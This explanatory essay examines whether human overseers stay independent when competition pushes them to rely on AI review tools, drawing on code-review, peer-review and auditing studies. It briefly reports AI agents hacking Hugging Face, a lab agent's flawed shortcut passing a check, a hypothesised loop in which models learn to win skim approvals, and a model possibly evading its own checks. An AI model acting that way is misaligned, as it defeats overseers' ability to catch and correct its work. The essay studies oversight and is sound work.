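# Whether human overseers can stay independent when competition makes them rely on AI tools

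## What independence means for an overseer who uses AI

An overseer is a person or body whose job is to check the work of others and who can object to it, correct it or stop it. Code reviewers, auditors, regulators and AI safety researchers are all overseers in this sense. Much of the work they must check now comes from AI systems or people using them, and it arrives faster than anyone can read it. Many overseers have therefore begun to check it with AI, and people disagree about whether these checks are still independent.

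Code review shows the problem clearly. Before a programmer's change enters a shared codebase, a colleague reads it as a "pull request", comments on it, and approves or rejects it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company. One had realised that he could spend "8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews", so he wrote an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task of many steps, to review with him. The agent collects comments on the waiting pull requests and ranks them in a report, and he goes through the comments one at a time. He has chosen not to let it run every day on its own, because reviewing code is his main way of knowing what is happening in the product.

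His situation is common. Of the 2,590 developers in the survey that followed the interviews, 82% had used AI for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed another firm for 28 months and found that the number of pull requests tripled in about a year. When a reviewer in this position approves a change after reading an agent's report, the company's records show that a human approved it, but not whether the reviewer added a second judgement or repeated the agent's.

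### What a second judgement is for

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. A second reader reduces risk by catching what the first one missed, and so helps less if the two tend to miss the same things.

Suppose an author and a reviewer each miss one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, one fault in a hundred gets past both. If the reviewer misses exactly the faults the author missed, the review catches nothing and one in ten gets through. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a formula for the cases in between. When both parties miss a share *p* of faults and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss a given fault is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, 5.5 faults in a hundred get past both,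 so the reviewer catches half as many of the author's missed faults as an independent reviewer would.

Independence therefore depends on whose work the reviewer is checking. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, treats it as a property of the reviewer and author as a pair, because the same reviewer may be independent of one author but share another's blind spots.

An overseer must also be able to act on the faults they notice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when needed.

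### Three senses of independence

Arguments about AI-assisted oversight often conflate three kinds of independence. *Independence of judgement* means that the overseer's verdict rests on evidence and reasons the overseer has weighed, and could differ from the AI tool's output. The *ability to work unaided* means that the overseer could still do the check, or a useful sample of it, if the tool became unavailable or was no longer trusted. *Institutional independence* means that the overseer does not depend on the party under review for money, tools, access or permission to publish.

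An overseer can have one of these and lack the others. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, describes a hypothetical radiologist whose software flags anomalies very accurately. By the hundredth scan, she has drifted from evaluating the image to confirming the software's findings. She could still read the scan alone, so her skill is intact for now, but she is no longer exercising her own judgement.

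A tax auditor might be in the opposite position. Say she uses an AI tool to pick sixty suspicious invoices out of two million, reads each one, and overrules the tool on twenty. Her judgement on those sixty is her own, but she could not have found them without the tool, and she has no view on the invoices it passed over.

Institutional independence is just as easy to separate from the other two kinds. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an incident in which agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days to form their own understanding of what the agents had done. OpenAI controlled the building and could redact the text.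 The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Even if their judgement was free, they needed the company's cooperation to exercise it.

Ghanem worries about the reverse case, in which two organisations have separate owners, managers and budgets but license the same AI model. They would meet the usual standards of independence and still share the same blind spots. Those standards mostly concern organisations. A 1993 National Academies report on software verification called independence the "most misunderstood" feature of such work and described it as a team's freedom to operate without interference or restraint. IEEE Standard 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, divides it into technical, managerial and financial independence. Ghanem objects that organisational separation was only ever a proxy for what matters,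 which is that the two organisations fail in different places.

Ghanem and Al-Bander would replace the yes-or-no question with grades from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how many AI components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence without anyone noticing. The control scale runs from self-review, to a second team in the same reporting line, to an outside firm paid by the organisation it audits, to a body that another party appoints and pays and that has an enforceable right of access. The audit as a whole gets the lowest of its three grades, so a well-funded outside auditor scores poorly if it relies on logs that the audited company could have edited. This is an improvement on a yes-or-no label, but none of the scales measures whether the audit team could work without its tools, although a human who actually repeats a check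 counts as sharing no components with the AI system.

### From search aid to only reader

An overseer can use AI for anything from looking up an unfamiliar function to reviewing a file they never open. The lightest use is help with searching, understanding and editing. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 79% of those who answered a question about their use of AI in review used it to understand a pull request and guide their reading, and 67% discussed comments with it to refine them. The reviewer still reads the changes and decides. This kind of use puts the reviewer's judgement at risk only when the tool influences where they look, because whatever it ranks last may get no attention. In the survey, 25% used AI to prioritise the changes within a pull request and 13% used it to prioritise between pull requests.

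Even this light reliance on AI can weaken institutional independence. An inspector who examines an AI company with that company's own model depends on the company from the first query, however carefully the inspector thinks afterwards. Using the tool sparingly doesn't remove this dependence, because it comes from who supplies the tool.

AI can also serve as a second reader. In radiology, this means that the radiologist reads the images without AI results, then reviews them again with the AI's analysis as a double check. Many approved products work this way, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), which presents Google's reviewing system, describes a similar arrangement for academic peer review. An AI writes a full review, and neither it nor the human reviewers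 see the other's work before writing. This order protects judgement best because the person commits to a view first. It also keeps the person in practice, but it saves the least time because someone still has to read everything.

In practice, an AI used as a second reader often replaces a human one. Breast screening commonly uses two radiologists per scan. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, found that in the most common set-up the AI replaced one of them, and a human specialist settled disagreements between the AI and the remaining radiologist. Each scan still had a human reader, but if that reader and the AI both missed something, there was no second human who might spot it.

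The strain on judgement is greatest when the AI reads first and the human edits its report. The developer with the home-made agent works roughly like this, and so do many of his colleagues. Among respondents, 46% had AI generate comments and then chose which to post, and 39% edited them before posting. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a software score rating a defendant as likely to reoffend. The score can act as an anchor, making the judge more likely to reach the same conclusion and more alert to facts that fit it. According to Ghanem, when a person reads the machine's verdict before forming a view, their errors are no longer statistically independent of the machine's. The Google paper warns that peer reviewers who start from an AI draft may end up checking the draft instead of the submitted paper, because they have to hunt for criticisms that the AI invented. The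 human's ability to work unaided also starts to weaken, since they no longer practise the first read.

In the most extreme arrangement, AI is the only reviewer. Among the developers, 23% had AI comments sent automatically and unedited, though a person may also have looked at the same code. In some breast-screening studies, software cleared the lowest-risk scans, between 20% and 70% of the total, with no radiologist involved. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68% as automated review spread.

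If no person reads an item, there is no human judgement about it that could be independent. People can still oversee the system as a whole, for example by tracking error rates over weeks and retraining or redesigning the system when those rates drift. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. It makes the ability to work unaided more important, because somebody has to check a sample of the machine's decisions without using the machine. Otherwise, the audit only shows that the tool's outputs are consistent with each other.

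### Automation bias, deskilling and scalable oversight

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Sterz and colleagues note that it becomes more likely as a system gets more reliable, because it is then rational to attend to something else. Sharma et al. (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect examples of the shortcuts people take, such as treating fluent prose or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Even experienced programmers, they note, assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

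*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it. The World Economic Forum piece describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts without writing any, and who may lose the ability to notice when a clause is missing. Automation bias can affect an expert one day and be gone the next, but deskilling takes longer to develop and is harder to undo.

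AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge well on their own. These methods usually involve help from other AI. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Researchers hope that judging the argument is easier than answering the question.

### What an overseer needs

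Sterz and colleagues propose that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, control their own actions, and want to do the job properly. Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into more practical requirements, such as that the relevant signals reach the overseer in time and that the overseer has permission to act on them. Put together, an overseer needs information, skill, time, willingness and authority.

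Overseers have less information than they appear to, even when AI summaries are available. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of developers said they met authors who could not explain or justify their own changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 26% said less often. A reviewer can ask an AI what the code does, but can't learn what the author intended if the author never formed an intention.

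An overseer needs skill to interpret the information and enough time to use that skill. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about fifteen seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Similarly, 35% of code reviewers said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

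An overseer's willingness to object depends heavily on what the people around them reward. One developer told Newman and colleagues that authors in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Paperwork can also discourage objections. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report each time they overrule a system may let a bad output stand when they doubt they could justify the override.

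An overseer's authority has to be real. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that, in an experiment that ended in a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than participants who had one. Decision support can give overseers more information about a situation, but it can't make up for the lack of a meaningful choice.

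An AI tool affects several of these conditions at once. It frees time and can add information, but it may erode the overseer's skill and willingness to double-check. Neither of the two frameworks requires an overseer to be able to manage without the tool, and Gaube and colleagues explicitly allow technological support. The World Economic Forum piece, by contrast, makes the overseer's ability to work unaided its central test. This difference matters because an overseer could meet all five conditions while the tool is running and fail most of them when it goes down.

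People disagree about whether an overseer who relies on AI can stay independent. One view is that such an overseer still signs off but can no longer disagree. Defenders of AI-assisted oversight answer that a human who can read only a fraction of the output protects very little, and that checking can keep up only with help from AI. Others focus on the institutional questions of who pays the overseer, who supplies the tools, and who can block publication. Settling the disagreement requires knowing whether competition leaves overseers any choice, whether people who take advice from an AI still catch its errors and keep their skills, and whether an AI assistant misses the errors of the AI it checks. It also requires knowing whether a weaker judge can reliably check a stronger system, and whether overseers can depend on others for tools and access and remain free to object.

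## The view that reliance on AI hollows out oversight

People who hold this view usually accept that AI tools help reviewers find faults. They worry about what years of using the tools do to the reviewer. The parts of the argument come from several writers, and together they run like this:

1. Checking work takes skill and attention.
2. People gain and keep both mainly by doing the work themselves.
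3. AI tools take over the work, and then much of the checking.
4. Each round of delegation therefore leaves overseers less able to check the next.
5. Organisations that hold back lose to competitors that don't, so the delegation continues.
6. In the end, overseers approve work they could not have objected to, because they no longer understand it well enough.

By then the overseer has lost both independence of judgement and the ability to work unaided, although their name is still on the approval.

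### Bainbridge's irony

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out most of this reasoning in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the people who run industrial plants. Designers automate a plant because they think human operators are unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks nobody could automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

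Bainbridge thought this arrangement wore away the skills it relied on. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so after years of watching, the experienced operator may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators also take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people remember what they use often and learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

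Bainbridge also wrote, citing earlier studies of vigilance, that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also described a problem that practice would not fix. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can't follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

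Not all of this applies to auditors and reviewers. Bainbridge grants in her conclusion that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. An auditor with a month to examine a set of accounts doesn't have to watch a dial continuously, so the half-hour limit matters less. But fading knowledge is just as much a problem for the auditor, and time pressure returns as the volume of work grows.

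### From control rooms to AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They point out that the person overseeing an agent is often also its user, who wants the task finished but must judge whether each step is safe. After enough permission requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Those who learn a task with an agent from the start may never acquire the expertise to take over from it.

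In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that agents differ from earlier tools because users hand over discretion as well as action. A user gives the agent a goal, and the agent chooses the method. Like Sterz and colleagues, Passi and Singh worry that people watch a reliable system less closely.

Fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how an AI agent's mistake can pass a check. Researchers asked the agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically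 wrong". The team found the mistake only by going back over the agent's steps.

A reviewer who looked only at the output would have approved it. The scientists caught the error because they knew how their laboratory does such calculations and took the time to look. The case is good evidence that checking takes skill, but it provides no evidence that working with agents had eroded the scientists' skill. It also suggests that checking takes time. In another example from Passi and Singh, five agents answering a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents exchanged 90 messages, a log of 7,230 words.

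Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, including approvals, and a tired overseer tends to approve plans that read smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes, they train the model, intentionally or not, to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which give the next overseer even less reason to look closely.

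They call the loop "potential" and report no training run in which it happened. The loop also depends on human approval continuing to steer training. They note a shift towards training on feedback from other AI models, which would weaken the loop but also give people less chance to correct the model.

### A threshold of understanding

According to Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of fading gradually. Their "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" is the least understanding a person needs, in a given role and with a given AI system, to do three things:

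- test an output beyond asking whether it looks plausible
- rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure
- recognise when the work should stop and go to someone else

Being good at one of these can't make up for being unable to do another. They call oversight below the threshold "empty oversight", in which a person still approves decisions but could not govern them.

Proponents of this view expect oversight to collapse abruptly because on ordinary days the tool fills the gaps in the overseer's understanding. Tests pass and dashboards look normal. The gaps matter only when something unusual happens and the overseer has to work out which assumption failed. Proponents also think better AI doesn't remove the danger, because rarer failures give people less practice and make the decline in their skills harder to notice.

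This position paper does not measure a threshold in any profession. Its reasoning also fits a steady decline in understanding that nobody notices until an emergency. Regular tests without AI, which Lin and colleagues recommend, would detect a steady decline early but might give little warning of a sudden drop.

Some people at AI companies already describe something like empty oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A few remarks can't show how common the experience is, but they are what we would expect if this view were correct. Bodkin and colleagues blame volume more than difficulty. They argue that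 AI output threatens to overwhelm human review long before it becomes too hard for experts to follow. If they are right, overseers are losing track of work they could still understand if they had the time.

### When a human signature makes things worse

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, makes a related objection that would apply even if overseers kept their skills. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. After reviewing research on how people use algorithmic advice, Green concluded that most people could not perform the oversight these policies assigned them, however skilled they were at the start.

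In that case the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty system acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, acknowledged that a risk score called COMPAS was imperfect but let judges consult it in sentencing if they used their discretion. When such a system fails, the official who signed the decision can take the blame instead of the vendor that built the system or the agency that chose it. Passi and Singh call people in this position "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish.

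The charge that oversight rules give systems false legitimacy is only as strong as the evidence that human oversight fails. Green cites one partial exception, an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The evidence also predates current language models. Green would require agencies to show that human oversight works in the setting at hand, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm, but doesn't propose abandoning such oversight.

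### Why competition matters to the argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition can stop an organisation from delegating less to AI, even if it sees the danger. They expect that companies that insist on strict human oversight will probably lose ground to companies that cede control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. States that rely on people for defence or regulation face similar pressure from rival states. This is part of a larger thesis that AI could strip people of influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover.

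Kulveit and colleagues also expect the loss of skill to start before the tools are ready. Once people believe AI will soon do a job, employers have less reason to train anyone for it, and young people have less reason to learn it. An accounting firm that expects to automate its audits in five years might hire fewer trainees today. It would then need the automation more, because fewer of its people could do the work.

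Proponents of this view foresee oversight boards that still exist but struggle to control the systems they oversee, and human reviews that rely on yet more AI. This is a forecast, and others dispute it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. The competitive argument also applies to some overseers more than others. A company can cut back its internal review to move faster, but it can't drop an audit that the law requires of it and all its rivals.

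### Does the argument prove too much?

Auditing survived when calculators took over arithmetic and search engines took over much of the work of looking things up. If delegation alone could hollow out oversight, it should have done so already. Sceptics expect people to learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a plan of many steps. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents are changing so quickly. Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the calculator, which did the sum but left a person to decide which sum was worth doing, while AI increasingly does both. Lin and colleagues say that their threshold is "not nostalgia for manual work", because a programmer can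 forget a language's syntax and still be a good overseer, as long as they can reason about how the program might fail.

These replies answer the objection by narrowing the claim to tools that take over the judgement of what counts as evidence or as an error. An auditor who uses AI to find invoices and then reads them may be at little risk. This distinction is hard to maintain, though. Lin and colleagues say that doctors need not be able to diagnose patients without AI, yet one of their proposed tests asks doctors to list the possible diagnoses unaided.

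Even the narrower claim needs evidence. Checking takes skill and attention almost by definition, but it takes experiments to find out whether reviewers who use AI lose their skills and whether they accept its bad advice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi rely partly on users' own reports and on brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model, a task fairly different from auditing.

A loss of skill doesn't by itself make oversight worse. Suppose a reviewer working alone once caught 70 faults in 100 but, after years of delegating to an AI tool, would now catch only 40. The tool catches 80. If she and the tool miss faults independently, only 12 in 100 get past both. Even if she merely repeats the tool's verdict, 20 get through, which is fewer than the 30 she used to miss on her own. The loss of skill matters when the tool breaks down or someone tampers with it, because she then misses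 60. The tool may also catch fewer than 80 when it checks work by a similar AI. The hollowing-out argument is therefore stronger as a warning about cases in which the tool fails than as a prediction that AI-assisted reviewers will catch fewer faults overall.

Most people who hold this view think organisations could prevent the decline by giving overseers regular practice without AI. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, and added, "If this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided." Both kinds of practice take time and money, so whether oversight declines depends on whether competing organisations will still pay for them.

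## The view that only AI-assisted oversight can keep up

People who defend AI-assisted oversight argue that an overseer who turns the tools down will check a smaller share of the work each month as the volume grows. That overseer's judgement stays fully independent on whatever they read, but everything else goes unchecked.

### How much one person can read

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose a reviewer used to spend ten hours a week on 2,000 lines, or 18 seconds a line. If the volume rises eightfold and her hours stay the same, she has 16,000 lines and just over two seconds for each. She can skim them all, or read one line in eight at her old pace.

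Suppose a human reviewer catches 70% of the faults in code she reads properly. If she reads a random eighth of the code, she catches about 9 of every 100 faults. An AI reviewer that covered all the code would only have to catch 10 in 100 to catch more than she does. If it caught 30 and she kept reading her eighth without looking at its comments, the two together would catch about 36, provided they missed faults independently.

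She could do better by choosing what to read. If half the faults were in the riskiest eighth of the code, and she knew which eighth that was, she would catch 35 in 100 on her own. But risky code can be hard to recognize. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login checks on a live service. The company's AI reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it themselves.

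Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. It better reflects reviewers' workload, since someone has to read the bad lines too. Review hours can also grow, but perhaps not fast enough. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers grew by half, but the load on each still doubled. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

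The study supports the claim that people can't keep up, but it also counts against the hope that AI will give them time to read carefully. By the end of the study, AI was reviewing about 84% of pull requests, and the human reviews had become thinner. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though many defects never lead to a reversal.

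The arithmetic also depends on output continuing to grow. A company could merge code only as fast as its staff can read it, if it could survive falling behind competitors that merge faster.

### What AI brings to checking

Supporters argue that AI can check so much because checking often takes less work than producing. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but which anyone can check at a glance. Similarly, a team might spend years building a website like Instagram, while a visitor can quickly tell whether it works. But a completed sudoku that passes the check is certainly right, whereas a website that works when someone clicks on it may still leak passwords. This difference matters for oversight because ruling out every fault can be hard even when finding one is easy.

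In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's AI code reviewer on faults that people had already confirmed, and varied how much computation it could use. The reviewer found a large share of the serious faults with a small fraction of the computation that had gone into writing the code. As it was given less computation, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test also left out any faults that people had never noticed.

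AI reviewers also don't tire, whereas Bainbridge put the limit of human vigilance at about half an hour. Anthropic's system sends several AI agents to look for bugs in each code change, with more agents for larger changes. It reports issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. After Anthropic introduced it, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That is impressive if they checked the findings, but the rate would also be low if they accepted them without checking.

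Somebody still has to read the comments, and that person does get tired. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalls dismissing the AI's comments and discovering only after an hour of digging that the AI had been right. For this reason, the OpenAI team tries to make each comment worth the reader's time, by maximising

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

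Suppose fixing a real fault now would save an hour, checking the comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. A comment with an 80% chance of being right would save an average of 48 − 10 − 4 = 34 minutes. At a 20% chance, the result is 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so the reviewer should not post the comment, even though one in five such comments would be correct. OpenAI knowingly accepted that its reviewer would find somewhat fewer faults in return for fewer false alarms. A review with no comments therefore doesn't mean that the code is safe, and Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on clean reviews "a serious risk".

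### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to think about whether such tools help overall. It discusses AI companies that automate their own research, and defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. A company's capacity for oversight includes its experts, their time and their tools, but some of it can go unused, for instance because using it costs money.

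Automation could narrow the gap in several ways:

- Researchers who no longer do routine coding have more time for oversight.
- AI agents leave logs and records of their reasoning, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's.
- AI tools may check work more cheaply than people, or better.
- Companies can monitor an agent continuously, which would be impractical and socially unacceptable with employees.
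- More capable systems may make fewer errors, so their work needs less oversight.

Some of these possibilities could backfire. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may spend the time they save on making AI more capable, which creates more to oversee. Logs help only if somebody reads them. In the fruit-fly laboratory, the scientists found the agent's mistake by going back over its steps, but nobody can do that for thousands of agents without using more AI. Chan and colleagues also list ways automation could widen the gap, such as companies employing fewer researchers, or researchers losing their detailed knowledge of the code. They propose measurements because they don't think anyone yet knows which effects will dominate.

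### AI reviews for 22,977 papers

The largest test of this view in academic peer review took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The conference received more than 30,000 initial submissions, about twice as many as the year before. Its organisers recruited over 28,000 people to review them or oversee the reviewing, nearly three times the previous number.

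*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. Each paper also received at least two human reviews. The AI system used OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine each paper in stages, including its experiments, mathematics and place in the literature, and then to critique and revise the draft review. Producing all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. At three hours per review, human reviewers would need almost 69,000 hours to do the same job.

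A voluntary survey drew 5,834 responses, each about a single review. Authors sent 3,075 and committee members sent the rest. About a third of all responses concerned AI reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors, and 0.61 higher for raising points they had not considered. They also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Overall, 53.9% considered the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

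People can be satisfied with a review for bad reasons. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, another large AI conference, in which the researchers padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding any content. Evaluators scored the padded versions about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Authors also rated reviews that recommended accepting their own papers 1.4 points above reviews that recommended rejection. Both biases could have raised the AI's ratings at AAAI-26, where respondents complained that its reviews were too long and it never recommended rejection. Disappointment with human verdicts can't fully explain the ratings, though, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

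Biswas and colleagues also tested how well the system finds errors. They had an AI model plant 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference. The review system caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a model given a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness, at 76%, and worst on errors about a paper's significance, at 45%. Two people inspected a sample of 35 planted errors and agreed that only 22 were serious enough to belong in a review.

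In the test, a staged system beat a simple prompt. No human reviewers took part, so the test can't show that the AI beats them. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so a similar system might now score higher.

### A test on bugs that had already escaped

Anthropic ran a test that comes closer to ordinary oversight. It looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. According to Anthropic, its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they reached users if it had read every change to the company's code.

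This is stronger evidence than a survey, since the bugs were real and had got past skilled engineers. Adding a check that catches a third of the bugs that escaped the existing process would help even if the tool were worse than a human reviewer overall, though it would still miss the other two-thirds. The result doesn't show how many false alarms engineers would have had to read to find the real warnings, or whether they would have acted on the real ones when they were busy.

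The result may also depend on who wrote the code. Anthropic presents it as Claude catching mistakes that its engineers missed, but Claude has since come to write more than 80% of the code the company merges. Although Claude caught a third of the bugs that people missed, it may catch a smaller share of those missed by another copy of itself.

### Independence through procedure and the final say

Most supporters of AI-assisted oversight think an overseer can use AI and remain independent as long as the procedure leaves room for a separate judgement and a human makes the final decision. Anthropic's AI reviewer can't approve a change, for example. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) makes humans solely responsible for decisions, and the pilot's AI reviews carried no scores or recommendations. Some supporters go further, such as the software company StrongDM,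 which instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (quoted by Newman and colleagues).

Whether people see the AI's output before or after making their own judgment matters as much as who signs. AAAI told its 2026 reviewers that they would see the AI review only at the author response stage, or after the paper had been rejected. For the 2027 conference, AAAI again shows reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own, so they commit to a view before the AI can influence it.

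The senior committee members, who recommended which papers should go through to the second phase, had less protection than the reviewers. They could read the AI review as soon as it existed, and later they also received an AI summary of the reviewers' discussion. A person with the final say provides little independent oversight if they mostly see the case through the AI's account.

### Are better results enough?

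Critics object that a reviewer who merely repeats an AI tool's verdict is not an independent check, even if she catches more faults, because she adds no judgement of her own. Chan and colleagues' definition of oversight supports this objection because it includes understanding the work as well as having control over it.

Supporters can answer that oversight is meant to reduce harm, and that careful independent judgement about an eighth of the work does nothing for the other seven-eighths. This is a good answer for faults that eventually become obvious. If the website crashes less often, the checks are working, whether a person or an AI did the reasoning.

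The answer is weaker for faults that nobody would otherwise discover. Anthropic's test used bugs that had already caused incidents, and the AAAI benchmark used errors planted by a model, so a fault that neither the AI author nor the AI reviewer can recognise would not appear in either test. OpenAI faces this problem because the same model writes and reviews its code. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks. Developers change their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on fully AI-written pull requests and 53% of its comments on human-written ones. The team takes this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective, but these figures don't measure how many faults it missed.

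Supporters therefore still need somebody to check a sample without the tool, though this need not take much time. If the reviewer with 16,000 lines a week spent one of her ten hours reading code without AI, she could cover 200 lines at her old pace, and over months she would learn something about what the tool misses. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies go back over AI-generated work and compare how often it was defective under different levels of oversight. They expect this to take the most effort of the methods they recommend for tracking oversight.

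## The view that independence rests on institutions

All modern overseers rely on some help. A financial auditor starts from the client's own records, uses software to pick out unusual transactions, and may ask a specialist to value a building or a pension scheme. Most people still consider the audit independent because the auditor owns no shares in the client, earns the same fee whatever opinion they give, and can lose a licence or face a lawsuit for approving false accounts.

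People who think independence rests on institutions treat an AI tool like any other help. They care more about who controls the tool and who answers for the verdict than about how much of the reading the tool does. Say two inspectors examine the same AI company. One reads every document herself, but the company picks the documents and can end her contract. The other relies heavily on an AI model that her agency runs on its own computers, and she can demand any file and publish what she finds. On this view the second inspector is more independent, although she would struggle more if her tool broke down.

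The history of auditing gives the view some support. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the United States set up a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for a similar "auditor of auditors" for the companies that build the most capable AI. They point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused problems in many industries.

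### Independence in fact and in appearance

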